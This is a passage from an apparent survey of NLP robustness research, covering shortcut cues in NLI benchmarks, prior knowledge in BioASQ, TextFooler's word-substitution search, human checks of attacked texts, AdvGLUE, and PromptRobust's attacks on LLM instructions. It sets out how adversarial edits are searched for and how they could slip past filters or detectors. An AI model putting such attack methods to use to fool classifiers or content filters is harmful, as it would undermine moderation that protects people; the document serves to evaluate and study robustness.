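Memory of test items can't explain these results, because without nouns the LLMs keep about as much of their accuracy on the new MNLI-style items as on MNLI itself. All eight keep less on the cue-free items. When only nouns and verbs remain, they keep more on the cue-free items than on the MNLI-style ones, so the cue-free items are not simply more sensitive to deletion. Among the MNLI-style items, deleting nouns lowers accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on those the hypothesis classifier solves than on the others. This difference is statistically clear for every model except OLMo 3 32B, and the commercial models that showed no such difference on MNLI show it here.

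It is less certain how much of the robustness comes from shortcuts, because the LLMs still keep 37% to 57% on cue-free items without nouns. Either these items contain cues that the classifier can't find, or the remaining words sometimes support a genuine inference. The objection about "not" also applies here. In the MNLI style, 39% of contradictions contain a negation, so deleting it removes meaning as well as a cue. No contradictions in the cue-free style contain a negation, so the nouns and verbs have to express the contradiction.

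The new items are also easier than MNLI's, with intact accuracy between 93% and 100%. The MNLI-style hypotheses give the label away more often, and the classifier solves 65.5% of them, compared with 54.3% of MNLI's. Cue-free hypotheses are longer, which could affect how much an edit removes. Fourteen volunteers, none a native English speaker, checked the items. Most items received a single label, and the researchers kept an item only if every label matched the intended one. Some of the gaps are small, such as DeepSeek's four points without nouns. Because the models all saw the same items, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across eight separate experiments would be.

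### When a model already knows the answer

A model can also answer correctly without the evidence it was given by using stored knowledge of the subject. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies passages for answering each question. They edited the passages but not the questions. A classifier that saw only the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% for always giving the most common answer, so the questions' wording offered no obvious shortcut.

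The five LLMs in the comparison nevertheless kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passage, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. These figures use AUC instead of accuracy because most of the models defaulted to "yes" when the evidence was poor. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the questions, and biomedical knowledge is the most likely explanation.

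With only nouns and verbs left in the passages, the models kept 83% to 96% of their performance on BioASQ, compared with 38% to 47% on MNLI. The comparison is uneven because the MNLI edit also removed words from the hypothesis, while the BioASQ questions were left intact. The gap is smaller when only the improvement from adding the passages to the question is counted, but the open models and DeepSeek still kept 51% to 73% of that improvement, compared with at most 25% for the premises in MNLI. GPT-4o answered most of the BioASQ questions correctly without the passages, so its estimate is too uncertain to show whether the two datasets differ.

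Prior knowledge may also affect results on ANLI, since many of its premises come from Wikipedia. Five of the six LLMs with results for both edits did better on ANLI when the premise was removed and the hypothesis left intact than when nouns were deleted from both sentences. GPT-4o, for example, kept 37% with the hypothesis alone and 26% without nouns. A model can check a complete claim about a real person or place against what it knows, but deleting the nouns removes the name. Deleting numbers also did more damage on ANLI, where the four open models kept 65% to 71%, than on MNLI, where they kept 96% to 98%. Part of the contrast between the two datasets may therefore come from ANLI's reliance on specific facts, in addition to MNLI's shortcuts.

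## Attacks that search for a damaging edit

A searched attack looks for an edit that makes a particular model give the wrong answer, whereas deleting or shuffling words changes a test item in the same way for every model. In 2019, such an attack lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT models on reviews and NLI pairs from around 90% to below 15%. Later studies found that many attacked texts no longer fit their original labels, so those results exaggerate how easily an edit that preserves the label could fool the models.

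### How TextFooler searches

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which became one of the most widely used attacks on these tasks. TextFooler only has to send texts to the model and read the probability of each label, so it works without access to the model's weights.

TextFooler first ranks the words of a text by their influence on the answer. It deletes one word at a time and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls:

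I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

Here F_y(x) is the probability the model gives the correct label y for the text x. If deleting a word changes the model's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking.

Starting with the most influential word, the program looks for a substitute:

1. It collects the 50 words with the most similar word vectors, using vectors built to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
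2. It keeps only words with the same part of speech as the original.
3. It puts each of them into the text and discards those that change the text too much, according to a sentence encoder (a network that turns a sentence into a vector, so that a program can compare two sentences).
4. If any remaining substitute flips the model's answer, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

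One film review said the characters were "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". A recurrent network then classified the review as positive, though a reader would call both versions negative.

The similarity check may be weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text describes comparing each new version with the original, but the published pseudocode compares it with the previous version, so several small shifts in meaning could add up to a large one.

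### Searched edits and random ones

The table shows how TextFooler affected the accuracy of BERT-base, fine-tuned on each dataset. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews. Accuracy is in percent, measured on 1,000 test items per dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7% | 166 |
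| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9% | 827 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2% | 78 |

The attacked SNLI texts average eight words, so changing one or two was usually enough. IMDB reviews average 215 words, and the program changed about 13 words in each.

BERT's accuracy after the attack is far below chance on all five datasets because the search continues until the answer is wrong, which drives accuracy towards zero instead of towards chance. The low scores therefore don't mean that BERT understood less than a program that guesses. Retention, which measures performance from a baseline of chance, is of little use here.

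The attack did much less harm when Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random. BERT then scored 68.3% on MR and 59.2% on SNLI, keeping about half of its above-chance accuracy on each. Even these edits were harsher than ordinary noise, because the program still searched for a damaging substitute for each word it picked.

A simple calculation shows why a search does so much more damage. Suppose that each harmless edit has a chance p of fooling the model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n edits succeeds is

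1 − (1 − p)^n

If each edit has a 1% chance of being damaging, the chance of finding at least one damaging edit is 63% after 100 edits and 95% after 300. These numbers are only an illustration, because they assume that edits of the same text are independent, which isn't really true. Testing random edits estimates how the model will do with careless writers, while searching for damaging edits is relevant when someone is trying to get spam or hate speech past a filter.

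### Whether readers still give the same label

The attack success rate is calculated on the assumption that the edit doesn't change the correct label. Jin and colleagues checked this by having two native English speakers per task label a mix of original and attacked texts. The two versions received the same label for 92% of the 100 MR sentences and 85% of the 100 SNLI pairs. The lower figure for NLI fits an example in the paper, where changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" turns an entailment into a neutral pair.

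*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gave a less favorable assessment of TextFooler's output. People rated from 1 to 5 whether the edits preserved a text's meaning, with 4 standing for "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Jin and colleagues had asked whether the original and edited texts were similar, but Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. A grammar checker also found more errors in half of the texts after TextFooler edited them.

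In one of their examples, a damaged text makes a model look worse than it is. A review praised a film as a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. That counts as a successful attack, but many readers would also call the edited review negative.

The largest of these studies covers only sentiment. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people read texts from nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the attacked ones. The table lists seven of the nine attacks.

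| Attack | Where the substitutes come from | Readers giving the original label |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | A model that fills in hidden words | 55.4% |
| CLARE | A model that fills in hidden words | 55.4% |
| SememePSO | HowNet, a database of word meanings | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | A model that fills in hidden words | 71.1% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 74.8% |
| Fast genetic attack | Similar word vectors | 84.2% |
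| TextFooler | Similar word vectors | 85.9% |
| None | – | 88.8% |

Where an attack gets its substitute words seems to matter a great deal. A model that fills in hidden words chooses words that fit the sentence, so it can replace "wonderful" with "terrible", which fits most sentences about films equally well. Readers labelled reviews altered by BAE and CLARE, which use such models, hardly more accurately than by guessing. Readers' accuracy showed no statistically significant difference between reviews altered by TextFooler and the originals.

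Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the attacked texts into a different class. That overstates the effect of the attacks, because readers also disagreed with the official label for 11% of the unedited reviews. If readers made mistakes at the same rate on the attacked texts, the attacks changed the correct label of about 22% of them. The researchers also chose the texts so that light and heavy edits were about equally common, which may not match what the attacks usually produce.

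TextFooler's low ratings for meaning are compatible with its high rate of unchanged labels, because a reader may find a review odd and still see that its author disliked the film. In the same survey, people recognised 60% of the attacked texts as altered by a computer. This detection rate matters to an attacker who wants to deceive a human reader as well as a filter, but the model's answer is wrong whether or not people notice the edit.

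People can also find damaging edits. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had people replace words while preserving the meaning, and the participants produced a substantial number of texts that fooled a model. These were no more natural than the best programs' texts and kept the sentiment no better, but people needed far fewer attempts. So valid attacks on sentiment models exist, even if many published ones are flawed.

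### Tighter limits on the search

Morris and colleagues then tested how often TextFooler succeeds when its edits must stay closer to the original text. They used human ratings to set new thresholds, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of the original word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the original and edited sentences. (Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's own word threshold as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.) They also discarded any edit that introduced a grammatical error. The table gives the attack success rate against BERT in percent.

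| Dataset | TextFooler | With tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 |

On the three sentiment datasets, the average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4 ("agree"). Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to this type of attack when the edits preserve meaning and grammar.

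The limit on word similarity made the largest difference. Without it, the success rate on MNLI went back up to 82.7%, compared with 44.4% without the limit on sentence similarity and 15.4% without the grammar check. A longer search hardly helped, because the limits left few damaging edits to find. Under the tighter limits, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded on 12.0% of the MR sentences, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, although it used about 160 times as many queries.

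However, tight limits also exclude harmless edits, because two words can be interchangeable in a sentence and still have word vectors with a similarity below 0.9. The lower figures therefore measure BERT's resistance only to very close synonyms. The human ratings covered only sentiment, so nobody checked whether even these edits kept the label in NLI.

A training experiment also suggests that TextFooler damages its texts. Morris and colleagues added the attacked texts, with their original labels, to BERT's training data for MR. TextFooler's 7,382 examples lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences, while 825 examples made under the tighter limits raised it slightly. Edits that made the original labels wrong would have this effect, although the difference in the number of examples may have contributed.

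### A success rate that requires a valid edit

Gupta and colleagues built the question of validity into the score. Let C again be the set of items that the model labels correctly before the attack, and let y′ be the correct label of the edited text x′. Their stricter rate is

strict success rate = 100 × (number of items in C with f(x′) ≠ y, y′ = y and x′ not detected) / (number of items in C)

An attack now has to fool the model, preserve the correct label and get past a detector. The detector is a BERT model trained to distinguish ordinary texts from those altered by TextFooler. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of the ordinary MNLI pairs. This rate matters because a detector that rejected every text would stop all attacks.

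They ran five attacks on their 19 fine-tuned models, using MNLI and a set of news articles. The strict rate was much lower than the ordinary one. For TextFooler against GPT-2 XL on MNLI, the ordinary rate was 94.9% and the strict rate was 6%. The smallest gap on MNLI was for DeepWordBug, which changes letters instead of words, and it still averaged 51.5 points.

Part of the decline occurred because the edits changed the correct labels. On MNLI, three of the five attacks changed the correct label of about 40% of the items, averaged over the models, and BAE changed even more. On the news articles, the rate was between 11% and 32%. This fits the human studies, since one word can change whether a sentence follows from another more easily than it can change the topic of an article or the sentiment of a review.

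The detector probably explains at least as much of the decline. If TextFooler changed the label for about 40% of GPT-2 XL's items, roughly 55% would still be valid attacks that fooled the model. The detector would account for the remaining decline, from about 55% to 6%. The 6% is therefore a result for GPT-2 XL and the detector together, and GPT-2 XL alone may well have failed on more than half of the items.

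The test also favoured the detector, which was trained on examples from TextFooler, the same attack used in the test, though it also caught many texts from other attacks. The search did not try to evade the detector. A determined attacker would look for edits that fool both the classifier and the detector, which would raise the strict rate.

The labels are uncertain too, because GPT-4 assigned them, and Gupta and colleagues estimate that it was wrong 10% to 20% of the time. Such errors would make some labels appear to change even if every edit were harmless. If the errors were random and spread evenly over the two wrong labels, a reported rate of label changes of 40% would correspond to a true rate of 29% with 20% errors, or 35% with 10%.

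That correction assumes that every text has a correct label. One of the researchers checked samples of the attacked texts by hand and judged 35% of TextFooler's MNLI items and 17% of DeepWordBug's invalid, either because they made no sense or because two labels were equally defensible. GPT-4 agreed with this researcher on 80% of the TextFooler items, excluding the invalid ones. The 40% may therefore overstate how many labels changed and still understate how many items were spoiled.

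Each test also used only 100 items per dataset. At that sample size, a rate of 6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 13%. That is too wide to distinguish models with similar results, but the fall from 94.9% is far larger than chance could explain.

### How AdvGLUE selected its items

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people check the attacked texts in *Adversarial GLUE* before using them to compare models. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, applies 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI. They ran the automatic attacks against fine-tuned BERT, fine-tuned RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models, and kept an attacked item only if it fooled all three. Items from attacks on individual words also had to leave at least 85% of the words unchanged.

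Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining item. Wang and colleagues kept an item if at least four of them chose its original label. The table shows the attack success rate in percent before and after all these filters, averaged over the three attacked models.

| Attack | SST-2, before | SST-2, after | MNLI, before | MNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4 | 9.0 | 61.5 | 1.6 |
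| SememePSO | 89.1 | 8.3 | 78.5 | 3.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 |
| TextBugger | 88.1 | 8.9 | 69.4 | 8.9 |

Examples from TextBugger, which AdvGLUE uses to put typos into influential words, survived the filtering best on MNLI. People can usually tell which word the writer meant, even though the misspellings look worse than TextFooler's synonyms. Before the filtering, the workers' agreement on MNLI was 0.53 for TextBugger and 0.24 for TextFooler, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

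In Wang and colleagues' study, annotators rejected 50% to 70% of the attacked texts they saw. They disagreed about the label on 30% to 40% and chose another label for 20% to 30%. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of all the attacked texts, mostly for reasons unrelated to the label, such as failing to fool a second model. This breakdown doesn't support the paper's statement that around 90% of the attacked texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

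Even this figure is hard to apply to attacks in general, because requiring each edit to fool all three models probably increased the share of spoiled texts. An edit that turns praise into criticism should change any good model's answer, so it is more likely to pass that filter than a harmless edit, which may exploit a quirk of just one model. Some rejections also had nothing to do with the attacks. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the majority vote of the same group of workers matched the official label only 85% of the time, so the human check would have removed at least 15% of unedited pairs.

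About a third of the finished benchmark's SST-2 items and two fifths of its MNLI items come from sources other than searched attacks, including the tautologies of the older stress tests, CheckList's templates and ANLI's human-written hypotheses. These items were not put through the filters.

### Encoder scores on AdvGLUE

The table compares accuracy in percent on ordinary GLUE items and on AdvGLUE. The MNLI columns use the part of the test with the same genres as the training data.

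| Model | SST-2, GLUE | SST-2, AdvGLUE | MNLI, GLUE | MNLI, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 93.2 | 33.0 | 85.8 | 28.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 96.0 | 58.5 | 89.7 | 50.8 |
| ELECTRA-large | 97.1 | 58.6 | 90.7 | 14.6 |
| T5-large | 95.5 | 60.6 | 89.0 | 48.4 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 95.2 | 66.8 | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 96.3 | 57.9 | 91.0 | 58.4 |

The SST-2 scores are even weaker than they look, because a program that always answers "positive" would score 58.5% (830 of the 1,420 items are positive). RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa score about the same, and only ALBERT is clearly better.

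The better models' low averages on AdvGLUE come mainly from added distractions and ANLI's items, rather than from searched edits. DeBERTa scored between 62.5% and 74.9% on the five kinds of word-level attack, averaged over the tasks, but 47.2% on added distractions and 22.8% on ANLI's items. An AdvGLUE score therefore reflects both resistance to attacks and the ability to handle difficult inferences.

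ELECTRA's MNLI score is suspicious because it is less than half of what guessing would give, even though nobody had searched for edits that fool ELECTRA. The model also scored 23.0% on RTE, which has two labels. If the evaluation had swapped the two label names, the true score would be 77.0%, close to DeBERTa's 78.9%. Wang and colleagues instead treat ELECTRA's low average as evidence that their items fool models of different designs.

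### Whether an attacked item fools other models

Jin and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over between models by giving one model texts that had fooled another. BERT scored 87.9% on IMDB reviews that had fooled a recurrent network and 90.2% on those that had fooled a convolutional network, close to its 90.9% on ordinary reviews. Searching for edits that fooled BERT itself reduced its accuracy to 13.6%. On SNLI, BERT scored 59.3% and 67.7% on pairs that had fooled two older models, compared with 4.0% when attacked directly. Attacks on NLI thus carried over better than attacks on sentiment, possibly because more of them had changed the correct label.

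An attack that produces better text may transfer less well to other models. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), human raters judged that TextFooler produced the best text of several attacks on sentiment models, but its texts were the least likely to fool a different model. We would expect this if cleaner edits exploit the weaknesses of one model while cruder edits remove information that every model needs.

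Edits that fool one model can fail against a second copy of it. The BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in the AdvGLUE comparison were of the same types as the attacked models, but Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned them with different random seeds. A searched item entered AdvGLUE only if it fooled all three attacked models, so those models get every such item wrong. The new RoBERTa-large got between 49.8% and 60.5% of the word-level items right, averaged over the tasks. Its training was not designed to resist attacks, and a new search against it would presumably have found other edits that worked.

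### Old attacks and new models

For this reason, a high score on a fixed set of attacked texts cannot show that a model is secure. Let E(x) be the set of all allowed edits of an item x, all of which preserve its label. Then

worst-case accuracy = share of items with f(x′) = y for every x′ in E(x)

fixed-set accuracy = share of items with f(x′) = y for one x′ in E(x), found earlier against another model

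A model that gets every allowed edit of an item right must also get the stored edit right, so its worst-case accuracy on these items can be much lower than its accuracy on the stored edits, but never higher. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy was 87.9% on texts that had fooled a recurrent network, but 13.6% when the search targeted BERT directly.

This upper bound holds only if the stored labels are correct. If an edit has made a stored label wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so its score on the fixed set can fall below its true worst-case accuracy. The bound also applies only to the items in the set. AdvGLUE kept items on which three encoders had failed, and these may be harder than average even before the edit, so the score isn't an upper bound on worst-case accuracy for all of SST-2 or MNLI.

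AdvGLUE++ (2023) ran TextFooler, TextBugger, SememePSO and other attacks against early open LLMs. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) used it to test LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 14 billion on three tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI. It focused on compressed models, in which pairs of smaller matrices replace the weight matrices. Compression generally made the models more robust, meaning that their accuracy dropped less from ordinary GLUE items to attacked ones. Fine-tuning a model for mathematics or programming could make it less robust.

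The first result may be due more to the test than to compression. Compressing a model changes its weights, as training with a new seed does, so edits found against another model may be less effective. A compressed model that does worse on ordinary items can also appear more robust because it has less accuracy to lose. A new search against each compressed model would show whether it is actually harder to attack.

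The same applies to a comparison between encoders and LLMs. The items AdvGLUE found by search, like ANLI's items, were selected to fool encoders, which gives an LLM an advantage over a new copy of RoBERTa. AdvGLUE++ reduces that advantage for models that resemble the early LLMs it targeted, but not necessarily for the LLMs of 2025 and 2026. If a current LLM scored 90% on either set, it would be classifying most of these particular edited items correctly, but its score could be lower against a search aimed at it.

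Running TextFooler directly against an LLM would be feasible for short texts. It needed 78 queries per item to attack BERT on MNLI, and at that rate 1,000 pairs would require about 78,000 calls to the model. For 1,000 IMDB reviews, it would require more than a million. TextFooler also needs the probability of each label, which some providers don't return. Because an LLM's answers can vary between runs, the experimenter would have to test each successful edit again. People would also have to check that the edit hadn't changed the correct label.

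## What makes older and newer models hard to compare

Most of the evidence on how input edits affect classifiers comes from models that are several generations old, and researchers disagree about how to use it. Testing an old and a new model on the same items makes them easier to compare, but the models usually still differ in training, in whether they receive an instruction, and in how well they perform on unedited inputs. Each of these differences can greatly change a robustness score.

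### Whether old failures still count

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers often understate what current systems can do because they cite the failures of outdated ones. His main example is a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages of SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. Later papers cited the result as evidence of a weakness in deep learning in general, although the models had changed since the experiment. The first three rows of the table come from Bowman, and the last gives the best fine-tuned model in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Scores are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

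| Model | Year | Ordinary passages | Distracting sentence added | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 48% |
| BERT-base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 74% |
| XLNet-base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 78% |
| Best later model | 2023 | 93.8 | 84.1 | 90% |

If the two papers scored the test alike, Bowman was right about the size of the failure, which shrank with each generation of models. Even so, the best later model still lost almost ten points. The 2017 experiment is therefore fairly reliable evidence that distractions lower scores, but not that they halve them.

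Older and newer models are hard to compare partly because analyses lag behind model releases. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pre-trained models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, five covered only BERT, and the median gap between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Performance can change a great deal in that time. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later encoder of similar design, scored 96%. Developers have little reason to retest an older model's failures on a new one, though they routinely reproduce its successes.

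Bowman also objected to how researchers cite ANLI. One paper used ANLI results to claim that language models ignore negation, although a test made of items that fooled a model can't measure ability in absolute terms. Annotators often disagree for good reasons, so one could even build such a test on which a careful person scores zero. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current one, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

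He thinks understatement does practical harm. A company that sees its system work well every day will not believe researchers who call it incapable, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias.

Gupta and colleagues ran the old tests on newer models to find out which tests still expose a failure. They collected 177 papers on robustness from 2020 to 2022 and kept the 13 training datasets that appeared in at least four of them. This left 101 pairs of a training set and a test set. They considered a pair solved if at least one of their 19 fine-tuned models scored over 90% on the ordinary test set and no more than three points lower on the test set in the pair. Only 14 pairs met this standard.

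The exact number depends on the cutoff. Models trained on MNLI passed when tested on SNLI, with a loss of 1.3 points. Models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI lost at least 3.3 points, so that pair narrowly failed. The standard is also lenient, because one success among 19 models is enough to retire a test. Many of the pairs change only the source of the text, such as from film reviews to business reviews, so they don't measure how models handle typos or negation.

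Gupta and colleagues conclude that sentiment classifiers have largely solved their challenge sets, but they base this on two sets of edited IMDB reviews, which don't include CheckList's harder negations. Classifiers can also still do worse on text from a different source. When Gupta and colleagues tested IMDB-trained models on tweets, the smallest drop was from 89.1% to 81.3%.

More remains unsolved in NLI. Models still scored clearly lower on ANLI, parts of HANS, the counterfactually edited SNLI pairs, SNLI's hard items and some of the stress tests. On a set of diagnostic items sorted by linguistic phenomenon, the best score ranged from 95% in the easiest category to 30% in the hardest. Every MNLI-trained model lost at least 14.8 points on Dialogue NLI, which uses sentences from conversations.

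Retiring solved tests seems sensible for research on fine-tuned models, but these results don't show that a prompted LLM would pass them. Gupta and colleagues prompted only one model on these pairs, Mistral-7B, and it was too weak at NLI to show whether prompted LLMs in general would pass.

### Training on a dataset or reading an instruction

Encoders are trained on datasets that contain shortcuts, whereas LLMs usually receive only an instruction. If an encoder follows a shortcut and an LLM does not, the difference may come from the training data rather than the model. Data alone can have a large effect. For example, T5-11B scored much better on HANS after training on WANLI.

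*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of teaching the same model, RoBERTa-large, to do NLI from 200 labelled pairs. One method, AutoPrompt, leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a few words to place beside the premise and hypothesis so that the model fills a blank with a suitable label word. The words it finds often look like nonsense. The other method trains the whole model on the 200 pairs, using a human-written prompt with "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers. The researchers tested both methods on MNLI and a smaller NLI dataset, CommitmentBank, then shuffled the words of the prompt while leaving the premises and hypotheses intact.

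| Method | CommitmentBank | Prompt shuffled | MNLI | Prompt shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt, weights fixed | 68.3% | 54.2% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| Written prompt, model trained | 95.1% | 92.7% | 65.5% | 59.3% |

The same network scores about 90% with full training on MNLI. Its accuracy on one task can therefore range from 38% to 90%, depending on how people adapt it. That gap is much wider than the one between RoBERTa and most LLMs on MNLI.

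The choice of score also affects this comparison. Ishibashi and colleagues divide the loss in accuracy by the original accuracy, which makes the two methods look equally sensitive to shuffling on MNLI, each losing about a tenth. If only accuracy above chance is counted, the trained model kept 81% and AutoPrompt 22%, although AutoPrompt's figure is very uncertain because its original accuracy was so close to chance.

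The same problem affects their most surprising result. They edited hypotheses by hand so that entailments became contradictions and vice versa. The trained model's accuracy fell a good deal and AutoPrompt's did not, so they conclude that AutoPrompt is more robust to such edits. But at least on MNLI, AutoPrompt's accuracy was only 37.7% before the edits, which is already close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

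### The wording of the instruction

The encoders in the older studies received only the test item, whereas an LLM also receives an instruction, and an experimenter can edit either text. A typo in the instruction can affect every answer in the test, while one in a film review affects only the answer for that review.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, tested this by turning the older attacks on the instruction. The search looks for one change δ to the instruction P that does the most damage over the whole dataset:

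maximise, over all allowed δ, the sum over items (x, y) of L(f(P + δ, x), y)

Here f is the model's response to the edited instruction and an unedited item x, and L is a loss that grows as the response moves away from the correct label y. The researchers used seven attacks, including TextFooler, letter changes and the tautologies of the stress tests, which they now added to the instruction. They wrote 10 prompts of each kind, kept the three that worked best, and reported

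drop rate = 1 − s_attacked / s_clean

The table gives the average drop rate for each model.

| Model | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 3% | 6% |
| Flan-T5-large (0.8B) | 4% | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | −3% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 24% | 32% |
| Vicuna 13B | 83% | 67% |

Replacing words lowered scores the most, by about a third of the original score on both tasks. Adding tautologies lowered them the least, by 15% on SST-2 and 10% on MNLI. Including three solved examples in the prompt reduced the average loss from around 30% to 23% on SST-2 and from around 28% to 20% on MNLI.

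Vicuna accounts for more than half of the total loss behind these averages on both tasks. Its 83% loss on film reviews would leave it with an accuracy of at most 17%. Guessing would score far higher, so the result is hard to explain as a failure to understand the reviews. Many of its replies probably contained no usable label, which the scoring would count as wrong. A fine-tuned encoder can't fail in this way because it always chooses one of the task's labels.

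The table also can't show that GPT-4 was more robust than ChatGPT. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with the prompts their search had found for ChatGPT. Prompts found for one model usually do little harm to others. Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-4 was more robust in all tasks, but on SST-2 its performance dropped more than ChatGPT's.

The two Flan models lost the least, and one of them is by far the smallest in the table. Both were trained extensively on standard language tasks written as instructions. A model trained on a task may be able to identify it from the item and so depend less on the instruction. If so, an LLM's sensitivity to the instruction on SST-2 depends partly on whether it was trained on similar data.

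Later work confirms that prompt wording matters, though mostly on other tasks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which rewording the instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The paper also cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.4% with the worst. That model dates from 2023, so the gap may well be smaller for current models.

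*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average scores also gave more stable results when their style changed. This may partly be because a prompt with a nearly perfect average score leaves little room for variation. If the pattern is real, Zhu and colleagues underestimated how sensitive a typical prompt is, because they attacked only the three best prompts of each kind.

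### Format, reasoning and changing services

A prompt's layout can affect a model's score as much as its wording. In Brittlebench, a pair of quotation marks lowered a small Llama model's score to far below chance. Such a format error is weak evidence of how the model handles typos or negation in the item.

Studies also differ in how much they let LLMs reason before answering. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis switched reasoning off wherever they could, and Brittlebench ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while FLUKE let GPT-5 reason before answering. If one study tests a model with reasoning and another without, a difference in their results may be unrelated to the edits.

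Commercial services are also hard to compare because their providers can replace a model without changing its name. Zhu and colleagues expected their results for ChatGPT and GPT-4 to change for this reason. CheckList's results for three commercial sentiment systems stayed similar over about five months, but this is only one check. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the exact deployment names of their hosted models and the month of use. Rerunning the unedited items at the end of an experiment would also help, because if the model's accuracy on them has changed, its scores on the edited items are suspect too.

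### Different starting scores and different studies

Even models fine-tuned on the same task can be hard to compare. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) tested versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 of similar size on text altered by eight types of edit. In one, each letter had a 10% chance of being replaced. They measured robustness as a model's score on the edited text divided by its score on the original, and concluded that GPT-2 was the most robust of the three. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

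| Model | SST-2, unedited | Robustness score | SST-2, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.5% | 0.84 | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| T5-base | 93.6% | 0.84 | 78.6% |

After the edit, all three models are equally accurate. GPT-2 gets a higher robustness score only because it was less accurate before the edit. The distortion is greater on RTE, where GPT-2 scored only 56.7% on unedited items. Deleting the nouns left its score unchanged, but that score was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

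These results also conflict with an older one. In Moradi and Samwald's study, a single typo lowered BERT's score on SST by 16.7 points. Neerudu and colleagues damaged about one letter in ten, which means many typos in most sentences, yet BERT's score fell by only 15 points. The two studies used different sizes of BERT and probably different test sentences, but it is hard to believe that one typo does more harm than many, so something in how the experiments were run must explain much of the gap.

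We should therefore be careful when comparing an LLM's drop in score in a new paper with BERT's drop in an old one. If two studies of BERT can disagree this much about typos, a five-point drop for an LLM in a third study does not show that the LLM is more robust than BERT.

### Size and generation

Newer models are usually also larger, so it is easy to credit size for an improvement that came from better data or training. Comparing models of different sizes within one family is one way to separate the effect of size from the effects of data and training, because developers train these models on much the same text.

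Size made almost no difference to how much performance the two OLMo 3 models kept when nouns were removed from MNLI. In FLUKE, a larger size helped Llama 3.1 less with negation than with other edits. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Llama 2 models usually handled adversarially altered instructions better.

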